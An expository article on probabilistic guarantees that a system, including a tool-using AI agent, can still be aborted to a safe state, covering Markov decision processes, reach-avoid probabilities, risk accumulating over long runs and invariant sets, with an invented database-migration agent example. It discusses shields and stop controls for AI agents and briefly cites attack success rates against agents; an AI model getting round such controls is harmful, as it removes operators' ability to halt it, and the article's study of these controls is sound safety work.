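# Probabilistic guarantees of keeping a safe state reachable

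## What it means to keep a safe state reachable

An abort stops what a system is doing and brings it to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without doing further harm. A train standing at a platform is in a safe state, and so is a chemical reactor that operators have cooled and emptied. An abort can work only while some route still leads from the system's present condition to a safe state. Where chance affects what happens next, engineers usually cannot guarantee that such a route will stay open, but they can give a probability that it will over a stated length of time. The methods for proving and calculating these probabilistic guarantees come from control engineering, the automatic verification of computer programs, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. They are applied to systems ranging from aircraft and spacecraft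 to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software.

### Why stopping can do harm

Safely aborting a chemical process takes more than cutting the power, though that is nearly enough for an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, explains that a running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and that an abrupt halt may let them all escape at once, which is what the operators wanted to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and engineers commonly build the automatic shutdown so that a loss of power moves the process toward the safe state.

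Sometimes stopping is safe only up to a certain point. For take-off, that point is a speed called V1. eCFR's *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols*, part of the online edition of the US federal regulations, defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop the aircraft within the distance allowed for it. V1 is also the lowest speed at which, after the critical engine fails, the pilot can continue the take-off and still reach the required height in time. Past V1, braking no longer leads to a safe state. The flight can still be aborted in a useful sense, but the pilot has to take off with the failed engine, climb, and land later.

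A reliable abort can also end in the wrong place. On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car braked hard, hit the pedestrian, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the event as a side collision and began to pull over out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do to reduce risk after a crash. The car pulled the pedestrian forward. It should have stayed where it was, and Cruise changed the software accordingly.

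Staying put can also fail as a safe state, for example when a stopped car is in an ambulance's way. In March 2026 a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed what appeared to be a Waymo robotaxi sitting in the roadway while an ambulance tried to reach the scene of a shooting. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* quoted the head of the local ambulance service, who believed the delay had no effect on patients, and Waymo, which said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way.

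With AI agents, the difficulty is mostly in what remains after a halt. Perez notes that an agent that stops running leaves tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of them. The law recognises part of this problem. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. The mathematics does not resolve this objection because it takes a list of safe states as given, and a proof offers no protection if that list is wrong.

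### A model small enough to work by hand

The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the system is in one of a set of states, a controller picks an available action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Earlier history matters only through the current state. This is a strong assumption for a language-model agent, whose behaviour can depend on everything in its transcript. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts that engineers choose, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or whether an irreversible call has already gone out. The controller may still use the whole transcript to choose its action, but the environment's response is assumed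 to depend only on those facts and the action. This assumption fails if the engineers have left out something relevant.

A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose its actions. It may depend on only the current state and the step number, or on the whole history, and it may be randomized. The horizon is the number of steps over which the guarantee is meant to hold.

In this fictional example with made-up numbers, an agent is moving a company's records from one database to another. In state W (working), the records are consistent and the agent is continuing the move. In state D (damaged), a transfer has gone wrong partway through. State S (safely stopped) is the safe state, and in state L (lost), the records cannot be recovered. Once the system enters S or L, it stays there.

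| State | Action | Next: W | Next: D | Next: S | Next: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W | careful step | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| W | fast step | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.001 |
| D | stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | repair | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |

Suppose the system is in D and someone calls for an abort. Stopping at once loses the records one time in ten. The other course is to repair until the system is back in W and only then to stop. Let $x$ be the probability that this second course ends in L. A repair attempt goes straight to L with probability 0.01. With probability 0.95 it leads to W, from which the stop always succeeds. With probability 0.04 the system is still in D, and the controller faces the same problem again with the same $x$. So

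$$x = 0.01 + 0.04x, \qquad x = \frac{0.01}{0.96} \approx 0.0104.$$

Repairing until W and then stopping is the safest course. Its risk of loss is about 1.04%, compared with 10% for stopping at once. Trying a few repairs and then giving up is worse, because giving up while still in D raises the risk from 1.04% to 10% at that moment.

A rule that halts the system whenever something looks wrong would therefore do badly here, even though most people would write it first. Baheri and Wei assume that halting leads to a safe end with certainty from every state that is not already unsafe. Many tasks fit that assumption well enough, but a half-finished transfer does not. The example includes state D to show what changes when the assumption fails.

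The 1.04% failure probability also assumes unlimited time. With one step left, repair cannot reach S, so the controller must stop at once. With two steps left, it can repair once and then stop from whatever state it is in, which fails with probability $0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.1 = 0.014$. Each further step brings this probability closer to 1.04%. A probability of successful abort is incomplete without a time limit, and it may be badly misleading for a system that must stop before its fuel runs out.

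The quantity calculated above is a reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching a target set without first entering a forbidden one. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) includes a step limit in the definition, so the system must reach a goal state within N steps while avoiding the critical states. In this calculation, the target is S and the forbidden set is L. From D, the best reach-avoid probability is 0.9 within one step, 0.986 within two, and just under 0.99 with no limit.

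A state is abortable if some course of action reaches a safe state from it with at least a stated probability within a stated time. D is abortable at a required probability of 0.98 within two steps, but not at 0.99, however long the controller has. The machine is the same in both cases, and only the requirement differs. L is a lost state, meaning that no course of action can reach safety from it, so it is not abortable at any required probability above zero.

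A shield sits between the controller and the system, checks each proposed action against a model, and replaces those it does not allow. In W, for instance, a shield might allow stopping and careful steps but refuse fast ones. Choosing which actions to allow is harder than it looks, because a rule that judges each action separately can miss the risk over a whole run.

### The abort now, and the abort later

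People tend to confuse two different probabilities. One is the probability that an abort started now will succeed, which depends only on the system's current state and how well the abort is carried out. The other is the probability that the system stays abortable throughout the run, which depends on everything the controller does in that time.

An abort from state W always succeeds, whether the agent has been taking careful steps or fast ones, so a technician who tests the stop button in W will find that it works every time. But after one fast step, there is a one in a thousand chance that the system is in L, where no button works. Testing the button in W therefore gives little information about how likely the system is to still be in W when somebody needs the button.

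Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put the two together in one formula. Their running illustration is a robot helicopter learning to fly. At some moment, perhaps because fuel is low, the operators recall it, and it must get home. The probability of getting home is an average over the states in which the recall might find it:

$$\Pr(\text{safe return}) = \sum_{s} \Pr(\text{in state } s \text{ at recall}) \times \Pr(\text{return succeeds from } s).$$

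The flying policy determines the first factor and the return policy the second. A flying policy counts as δ-safe, in their terms, if some return policy makes the whole sum at least δ. (Their δ is the chance of success. Elsewhere the same letter often stands for the chance of failure.)

To apply the formula to the invented example, suppose the system takes one step from W and the recall comes immediately after. If the step was careful, the chance of loss is $0.001 \times 0.0104$, or about one in 96,000. If it was fast, the chance is $0.001 + 0.009 \times 0.0104$, or about one in 914. Most of the fast step's risk comes from slipping directly into L, which no abort procedure can prevent or undo, so improving the repair routine would barely reduce the total.

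An average of this kind measures how a policy does overall when it is recalled once, possibly at a random time, so a policy can pass even if it spends a few steps in a very exposed position. A stricter requirement is that every state along the way be abortable. Spacecraft designers impose it when a craft approaches a station. In *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024), which works through an approach to the planned Lunar Gateway station, the craft must be able to avoid a collision after a failure at any time step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a similar rule to a learning agent, which visits a new state only if it can safely return to the states it already knew to be safe. For AI agents, the requirement appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*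 (2026), under which human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent "at any point". A successful demonstration of the stop button does not establish this, because the requirement covers the whole run.

The two probabilities also differ in who chooses the actions. Designers write the abort procedure, so it is fair to judge the abort by the best result any policy can achieve. Before the abort, a controller that nobody fully understands may be choosing the actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines both the highest and the lowest probability of reaching a set of states over all policies, and the gap between them can be very wide. From W, the highest probability of reaching S is 1 and the lowest is 0, since a policy can never stop. Baheri and Wei therefore bound the chance of harm for the worst controller that their shield allows, so the bound holds whatever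 language model is used.

Two of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples clarify when a route back counts as open. In one, the agent does not know which of two versions of the environment it is in. Both contain a way back, but through different states, and the agent cannot tell which to take. Going there is unsafe even though a return policy exists in each version, because the controller must be able to choose the abort policy from what it knows. The other counterexample concerns attempts to label states or actions as safe. The same action in the same state belongs both to a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and to one that ends in an inescapable state with probability one, because the policies differ in how often they repeat the risky part. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies and cannot be reduced to a list of safe states and actions. For example, one fast step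 in W has the same entry in the table as a thousand fast steps, though the thousand are far more dangerous.

### How strong a promise can be

Guarantees of reaching a safe state come in three strengths. Under the strongest, the system reaches a safe state whatever disturbances occur within the range its designers allowed for. This is the goal of the spacecraft work. The guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance falls outside that range.

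The second kind of promise holds with probability one, also called almost sure, but unlike the first it does not cover every outcome. Suppose that repair in D led to W with probability 0.96, back to D with probability 0.04, and never to L. A controller that kept repairing would reach W with probability one, because the chance of still being in D shrinks toward zero with repeated attempts. After five attempts, that chance is about one in ten million. An endless string of failed repairs would still be possible, so the controller could not guarantee reaching W in every outcome or by any fixed deadline.

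Moldovan and Abbeel consider even this second promise too strict for most environments, because there is typically some very small chance of an unlucky sequence that breaks the system. A weaker promise holds with probability at least 1−δ over a horizon of T steps, where δ is the chance of failure that the operators accept. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, worked out this version for systems that mix continuous quantities with switches between modes. They point out that randomness turns reachability from a yes-or-no question into a matter of probability. Their method finds the starting states from which some policy keeps the system inside a safe region, over a finite horizon, with more than a chosen probability. They test it on a set of heated rooms where at most one heater can be on at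 a time and the temperature changes randomly, following a bell curve. A bell curve has no largest value, so no heating policy could keep every room in range with certainty, even for a single step.

In the invented example, an abort from W carries the strongest promise because the stop always leads to S in one step. An abort from D carries only the weakest, because both actions there have some chance of leading to L. The lowest loss probability from D is 1.04% with unlimited steps, or 1.4% if the abort must finish in two.

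## How small failure probabilities add up over a long run

A promise that holds with probability at least 1−δ over T steps covers a whole run, whereas engineers usually know the risk of a single step. The hazard connects the two. It is the probability of failing at a given step if no failure has come before it. Write $\lambda_t$ for the hazard at step $t$. A run survives two steps if it survives the first and then, having got that far, survives the second, which has probability $(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)$. Carrying on in the same way gives the probability $S_T$ of surviving all T steps:

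$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\lambda_t).$$

The product does not require the steps to be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this form for language-model agents and point out that $\lambda_t$ is an average over every history that could have led a run safely to step $t$. Two runs that have both reached step 50 may therefore face quite different risks at step 51.

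If the hazard has the same value $p$ at every step, the product becomes $(1-p)^T$. For small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$\text{total risk} = 1-(1-p)^T \approx 1-e^{-pT}.$$

The total risk therefore depends almost entirely on $pT$, so a system with half the risk per step can run twice as long at the same total. With $p$ at 1%, half of all runs have failed by step 69. The average wait for the first failure is $1/p$, or 100 steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use this average in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* when they write that a system with a 1% error rate is expected to fail after only 100 steps of a million-step task.

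| Risk per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

A risk of one in a million per step sounds negligible, yet over a million steps it ends nearly two runs in three.

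### The record-moving agent over a long run

Suppose the agent in the invented example takes only careful steps and, whenever a transfer damages the records, repairs them until the system is back in W. Each careful step then has the one-in-96,000 risk of loss calculated earlier (about 0.0000104). The risk is the same after a successful repair because the system is back in W. The constant-hazard formula therefore applies exactly if T is the number of careful steps and each step's risk includes the risk from the repairs that follow it.

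Over 1,000 careful steps the agent loses the records with probability 1.0%. Over 10,000 steps the figure is 9.9%, and over 100,000 it is 65%. If the company accepts a 5% chance of loss for the whole move, the agent can take

$$T = \frac{-\ln(0.95)}{0.0000104} \approx 4{,}900$$

careful steps. The risk of a fast step, about 0.00109, is 105 times as large, and the same 5% covers only 46 of them. A fast step would have to move more than a hundred times as many records as a careful one before it got more work out of the budget.

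### A bound that needs no independence

Often nobody knows how failures at different steps are related. Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, gives a limit anyway: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. For a run the proof takes two lines. A run that fails must have a first failure, and the probability that it comes at step $t$ is $S_{t-1}\lambda_t$, which is at most $\lambda_t$. Adding these up over the steps gives

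$$1 - S_T \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t.$$

The bound overstates the risk, but only slightly when $pT$ is small. When $pT$ is 0.05, the bound is 5% and the exact figure is 4.9%. In the worked example, a 5% budget allows 4,800 careful steps under the bound and about 4,900 under the exact formula. When $pT$ is 1, the bound is 100% but the true risk is 63%, and for larger $pT$ the bound is uninformative.

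Limiting the probability of failure in each short interval does not by itself limit it over a long run. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) simulated a noisy system that had to stay above a boundary. They compared four safety rules, making the controller take the riskiest action that each rule allowed. Three of the rules applied only to the immediate future. One of these, for instance, required a safety condition to hold over the next instant with 90% probability. The fourth rule constrained the long-run probability of staying safe and kept it near 90%. Under the other three, small risks accumulated and that probability fell well below this level.

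A second simulation included a strip just inside the safe region where the controls had no effect and the system drifted out. A system in the strip still counted as safe, although it could no longer be kept in the safe region. The chance of long-run safety fell to zero under the three short-sighted rules and stayed near 80% under the fourth.

These are toy systems with one setting of each rule, and the fourth rule depends on probabilities that the controller's designers must calculate beforehand. Its guarantee also covers only a fixed window, here ten time units, starting from each moment. Each window may carry a 10% risk of failure, so the risk can still add up across windows. Over ten consecutive windows, Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 100%.

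### Spreading a budget over the steps

If the horizon T is known, the simplest way to keep the total failure probability within δ is to allow each step at most δ/T. For a total of 5% over 1,000 steps, that is 0.005% per step. In the worked example, a careful step is within this limit at about 0.001%, but a fast step exceeds it at 0.11%.

Operators do not always know how long a run will last. They then need allowances whose sum stays within δ however many steps there turn out to be, and one choice is δ/(t(t+1)) for step $t$. Since

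$$\frac{1}{t(t+1)} = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{t+1},$$

neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total after T steps is $\delta(1 - 1/(T+1))$, always a little under δ. On a 5% budget the first step gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%.

Statisticians use schedules of the same kind to limit the chance that any of a long series of estimates is wrong. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) allots a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ to the estimate made from $n$ observations, and these probabilities sum to exactly δ over all $n$. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows any schedule δ/h(i) for which the values 1/h(i) sum to no more than one. Because the total limits the chance of an error at any step, the guarantee still holds when the decision to stop depends on what has happened so far.

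The allowance for each step has to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total stays within the budget. A constant allowance, however small, eventually adds up to more than any budget. An allowance of δ/t at step t also shrinks too slowly. It adds up to more than 5δ after 100 steps, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) rules it out because its sum grows without limit.

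A schedule designed for an unknown horizon can stop the agent much too early. In the worked example, the allowance δ/(t(t+1)) drops below the risk of a careful step at step 69, so an agent following the schedule would have to stop after 68 careful steps, having used about 0.07 of its 5 percentage points of risk. The operators would do much better to keep a running total of the risk the agent has actually taken and stop it when the total reaches 5%, which would again allow 4,800 careful steps. Deciding how best to divide the risk budget among different actions is a separate planning problem.

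An agent with a fixed risk of failure at each step cannot work forever, however those risks are counted. Every physical step carries that risk, even a careful one, whether or not anyone checks. The risk from statistical estimates can be limited by updating them less often, because a bound that is correct at one time stays correct later. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* therefore updates its bound only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives only 20 updates in a run of a million steps.

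### Steps that depend on one another

If two steps each fail in 1% of runs and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%. The chance is 1% if the same runs fail at both steps, and 2% if no run fails at both. In general, the chance of at least one failure lies between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities. For 100 steps that each fail in 1% of runs, it is between 1% and 100%, and 63% if the failures are independent.

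The 1% in this comparison is the fraction of all runs in which a given step fails. This differs from the step's hazard, which is the probability that it fails given that no earlier step has. Under full correlation, the hazard at the second step is zero because every run that would fail there has already failed at the first. Under mutual exclusion, the hazard is 0.01/0.99, slightly more than 1%.

Clustering failures in the same runs makes a run without failures more likely, as long as the failure rate at each step stays the same. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that some models' success as AI agents fell faster with task length than a constant hazard predicts, and attributed the gap to positively correlated errors. But at fixed failure rates, positive correlation would have made success fall more slowly than that. Either the steps in the longer tasks were harder, or the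 agents became more likely to fail permanently after early errors that they could have recovered from.

### Why short tests can mislead

The three-state model of Wang, Wen and colleagues shows the effect of such errors on a run that is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. With their illustrative numbers, at each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05, recovers with probability $r$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If the agent in the worked example repairs after damage, the states W, D and L have the same structure, with a recovery probability of 0.95.

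If contaminated runs never recover ($r = 0$), a tester who watches ten steps sees 5.5% of runs fail. Extrapolating to 100 steps at a constant hazard gives 43%, but the true figure is 89%, because nearly all runs are clean in the first few steps and more than half of the survivors are contaminated by step 100. If $r$ is 0.25 instead, the ten-step failure rate is 3.2% and the hundred-step rate is only 36%, so a short test hardly separates the two systems. To predict a long run, the tester would have to run the system for longer or plant errors and measure the recovery directly.

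There is evidence that language models do get worse after an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the plan and knowledge they needed for a long task and found them more likely to make an error when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though letting a model reason before answering reduced it. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite weaker evidence from a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They warn that hard tasks may cause both the first failure and the later ones.

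Better detection does not necessarily raise $r$ either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compared runs in which the agent noticed its first mistake with runs in which it did not. In software engineering, the recovery rate was 76% in both groups. In computer use, it was 18% when the agent noticed and 16% when it did not. The split is rough because a language model judged whether the agent had noticed, but detection that did not change what the agent did next would produce this pattern.

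The hazard can also fall during a run. If half of an agent's tasks carry a 2% hazard per step and the other half carry none, the average hazard at the first step is 1%. A tester who assumed it stayed at 1% would predict a 63% failure rate over 100 steps. The true rate is 43%, because the dangerous tasks tend to fail early and the tasks still running are mostly harmless. The rate can never pass 50%, since half the tasks carry no hazard.

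*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that 43.3% of episodes were unsafe when simulated attackers had up to four turns with an agent, and 49.4% when they had up to ten. The shorter test understated the risk over ten turns, but if the chance of a first failure had been the same on every turn, the ten-turn figure would have been about 76%. Some of the gap may come from episodes that ended before their tenth turn.

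Other systems show no single trend. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models would keep waiting instead of eating for twenty simulated minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, while Llama-3.1-8B's peaked early and had a second rise in minutes 14 to 19 that a ten-minute test would have missed.

### Many copies and one cause

A company may run a thousand copies of the record-moving agent, each on a different database and each with a 1% chance of losing it. On average the company loses ten databases, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it will almost certainly lose some, usually between four and sixteen, and will practically never lose them all. If every loss has a shared cause, such as a faulty update to software that all the copies call, there is a 99% chance that it loses nothing and a 1% chance that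 it loses all thousand. A team that can restore twenty databases a week can cope with the independent losses, but not with losing all thousand at once.

Clustering is especially damaging where one copy backs up another. If two backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that hits both, they fail together about eleven times as often.

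Meyerson and colleagues faced this problem in the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes about a million moves. They used a separate language model call for each move and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is wrong one time in a thousand and the errors are independent, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the risk of any error over the million moves is around 0.1%. The system finished without an error.

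Yet the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

In an earlier check, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But if every copy of the model failed on one move in 100,000, a sample of that size would include no such move about 90% of the time. If the copies also voted for the same wrong answer on those moves, a million-move run would almost certainly fail.

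## When a system can stay safe forever

A constant risk per step eventually ends every run, so a system has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk per step shrinks fast enough that the sum over all steps is finite. This usually happens because the system reaches a condition in which nothing more can go wrong, and an abort is a deliberate way to reach that condition.

Suppose the record-moving agent takes only careful steps. When a transfer damages the records, the agent can repair them and carry on, stop at once, or repair them until it is back in W and then stop. The table gives the chance that the agent loses the records in a job of at most the stated number of careful steps.

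| Response to damage | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and carry on | 1.0% | 9.9% | 65% | 100% |
| Stop at once | 6.3% | 10.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Repair, then stop | 0.66% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.04% |

An agent that keeps going eventually loses the records with probability one. An agent that stops after the first damage also eventually encounters damage, after 1,000 careful steps on average, but it faces the risk of loss only once. Its lifetime risk is therefore 10% if it stops immediately and 1.04% if it repairs the damage first.

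On jobs shorter than about 10,000 careful steps, however, the agent that carries on loses the records less often than the one that stops at once, because stopping from D is dangerous.

The cap on risk also limits how much work the agent does. An agent that stops after its first damage does only 1,000 careful steps on average, compared with about 96,000 for one that continues until it loses the records. The operators can accept more risk to get more work by letting the agent repair the damage and continue a few times. If it stops after its fourth damage and repair, its lifetime risk is $1-(1-0.0104)^4$, or 4.1%, and it does 4,000 careful steps on average. Allowing a fifth would raise the risk to 5.1%.

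The cap is much higher for fast steps. A tenth of the accidents that end a series of fast steps go straight to L, so even an agent that always repairs and then stops has a lifetime risk of 10.9%.

### The all-or-nothing result

S is an invariant set, meaning the system never leaves it once inside. Invariance comes in the same three strengths as a guarantee of reaching safety. A set is robustly invariant if no disturbance within the allowed range can push the system out, and almost surely invariant if the system stays inside with probability one. Bounded-probability invariance requires only that the system stay inside with at least a stated probability.

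Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that if a system's safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever. Otherwise, the chance is zero from every starting state. The result applies to systems whose next state is a continuous function of the present state and a random disturbance. It assumes that the safe set is compact (here, closed and bounded) and that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution on a compact range, with positive probability on every part of that range (full support).

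Wu and colleagues cite a result by Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*. A set is called absorbing if the system stays in it with probability one at each step. Tkachev and Abate prove that if the safe set is compact and the next-state probabilities vary continuously with the present state, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state exactly when the safe set has no non-empty absorbing subset. In that case, there is also a number of steps $m$ within which the system has at least some fixed positive chance of leaving the safe set, wherever it starts. The probability of staying safe therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor every $m$ steps.

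Their theorem covers systems that run by themselves or under a fixed controller. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) studies unlimited horizons for systems in which a controller chooses the actions and may use the whole history to do so.

### Why the best chance is either zero or one

The proof by Wu and colleagues begins with the probability $V(x)$ that a system starting in state $x$ stays in the safe set forever. After one step, the probability of staying safe from then on is $V$ at the new state. So for $x$ in the safe set, $V(x)$ is the average of $V$ over the possible next states, with $V$ counted as zero outside the safe set.

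Suppose $V$ is positive somewhere, and let $m$ be its largest value on the safe set, which some state attains. From any such state, the expected value of $V$ at the next state is $m$. No next state can have a value above $m$, so the next state must also have value $m$ with probability one. The same argument applies at each later step, so the system keeps visiting only states with value $m$. These states are all safe, so the system stays safe forever with probability one, and $m$ must equal 1.

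Under these assumptions, therefore, no system's best state can have a 70% chance of staying safe forever. Other states can have intermediate chances. In the worked example, D has a 98.96% chance under the policy of repairing and then stopping, because the system may or may not reach S from D.

The last step of the proof shows that the system stays in the set of best states under every allowed disturbance, not only with probability one. Suppose some allowed disturbance could push the system out of the set. The set is closed and the dynamics are continuous, so all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out too. Under full support, these disturbances together have positive probability, which contradicts the system staying in the set with probability one.

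Each assumption is needed for a particular part of this argument:

- **Compactness** ensures that some state reaches the largest value. Consider a machine that moves through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level $n$ it fails with probability $1/(n+1)^2$ and otherwise climbs one level. Starting from level 1, it survives forever with probability $\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{15}{16}\times\cdots=\frac{1}{2}$, although it can fail at every level and so has no invariant set. The theorem does not apply because the levels go on without end.
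- **Continuity** rules out sudden jumps in risk. If the levels of the same machine are placed at the points $1, \frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{3}$ and so on, adding the point 0 makes the set compact. The risk shrinks towards zero near that point, so continuity forces the machine at 0 to stay there without risk, which makes 0 an invariant set. If the machine instead failed at once whenever it started at 0, it could still survive forever from the other points without any invariant set.
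- **Independence** makes the chance of future safety depend only on the present state. If a disturbance depended on earlier ones, the designers would have to include the relevant history in the state.
- **Full support** matters only for the step from almost sure to robust. If designers allow for gusts of 20 metres per second at a site where the wind never exceeds 15, the system may stay in a set with probability one even though the set fails the robust test.

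Full support also makes the robust invariant set independent of how likely the disturbances are, since only their range matters. Wu and colleagues use this to handle systems whose disturbance distributions are unknown, and they estimate the chance of reaching the invariant set from samples. Full support can also make the set very small. In one of their examples, the safe region is a disc of radius 1, and the invariant set is a smaller disc covering 10% of that area. The smaller disc has to withstand the largest disturbance in the range, which is about 14 standard deviations from the average. From most of the rest of the region, the system usually moves towards the centre.

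### Finite models

Compactness and continuity hold automatically in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. An end component then plays the role of the invariant set. This is a set of states, with one or more allowed actions in each, such that those actions never lead out of the set and can take the system from any state in it to any other. Under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component with probability one. A controller therefore has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state exactly when the safe states contain an end component.

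In the worked example, S is the only end component among the safe states, and an agent that keeps working forever never enters it. From W, any careful step may lead to D, where a repair may lead to L, and a fast step may lead to L directly. Within any two working steps, the chance of loss is at least $0.001\times0.01$, or one in 100,000, so the chance of surviving a million steps is at most $0.99999^{500{,}000}$, or about 0.7%. With careful steps, the actual chance is about 0.003%.

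A computer can easily find an end component in a finite model by deleting unsafe actions and dead ends until none are left. Tkachev and Abate note that, for a system without a controller, the time needed to find the largest absorbing subset grows at most with the square of the number of states.

Whether a system can stay safe forever depends completely on which probabilities in the model are exactly zero. Tkachev and Abate show this by altering a system that can stay safe forever so that, at each step, it has a small probability δ of jumping to a random state that may be outside the safe set. However small δ is, the lifetime probability of safety drops to zero from every starting state. Suppose records in S have a one-in-a-billion chance of corruption at every step. Over a million steps this adds only 0.1% to the risk, but it removes the only end component, so no lifetime guarantee remains.

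A few thousand observed steps cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero. Tkachev and Abate note that a negligible change to a model fitted only to measurements can remove every absorbing subset. A claim that S is safe forever must therefore come from knowledge of how S works, for example that a copy of the records is write-protected. Perez objects that a halted AI agent leaves scheduled tasks behind, which is a reason to doubt that it has reached an invariant state.

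### Noise with no largest value

A bell-curve disturbance can take any size, so the range assumed by Wu and colleagues does not cover it. If such noise always has the same spread, it eventually pushes the system out of any bounded safe set. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, give an example in which a controller tries to keep a room between 23 and 28 °C while it is 15 °C outside. Each minute the temperature changes from $x$ to

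$$0.9x + 1.5 + u + w,$$

where $u$ is the heating or cooling, at most 2 degrees either way, and $w$ is a bell-curve disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees.

At any given step, a controller can do no better than aim for the middle of the range, 25.5 °C. Each edge is then 2.5 degrees away, or five standard deviations, and the disturbance is larger than that about once in 1.7 million minutes. Under any policy, the chance of staying in range is therefore at most 74% for a year, at most 5% for ten years, and zero forever.

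The result changes if the disturbance is bounded. At 23 °C, full heating would bring the room to 24.2 °C without any disturbance, so a controller can keep the room in range forever if the disturbance never exceeds 1.2 degrees. If it can reach 1.3 degrees, a long enough spell of the strongest cooling disturbances would overcome full heating, and the lifetime probability falls to zero. But starting from 25.5 °C with the heating on full, such a spell would have to last at least twelve minutes, which is too unlikely to expect during the life of any building. A lifetime probability of zero therefore does not indicate how soon a failure will come, and a guarantee for a stated number of years would be more useful here.

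Noise can be harmless near a state where it fades to zero. Tkachev and Abate analyse a system whose state $x$ becomes $\mu x + \sigma x\xi$ at each step, where $\xi$ is drawn from a bell curve and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed numbers. The noise is proportional to $x$, so a system at zero stays there. For a system that starts elsewhere between −1 and 1, the chance of staying in that interval forever depends on the average of $\log|\mu+\sigma\xi|$. If the average is negative, the state tends to shrink towards zero, and the chance is positive when the system starts close enough to zero. If the average is zero or positive, the system leaves the interval with probability one.

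### Invariance with a stated probability

Gao and colleagues define sets that offer a useful promise even when no policy can keep the system inside with certainty. In an N-step probabilistic invariant set with probability ε, every state has some policy that keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least ε. In the infinite-horizon version, the same probability must hold forever. (Here ε is the chance of success.)

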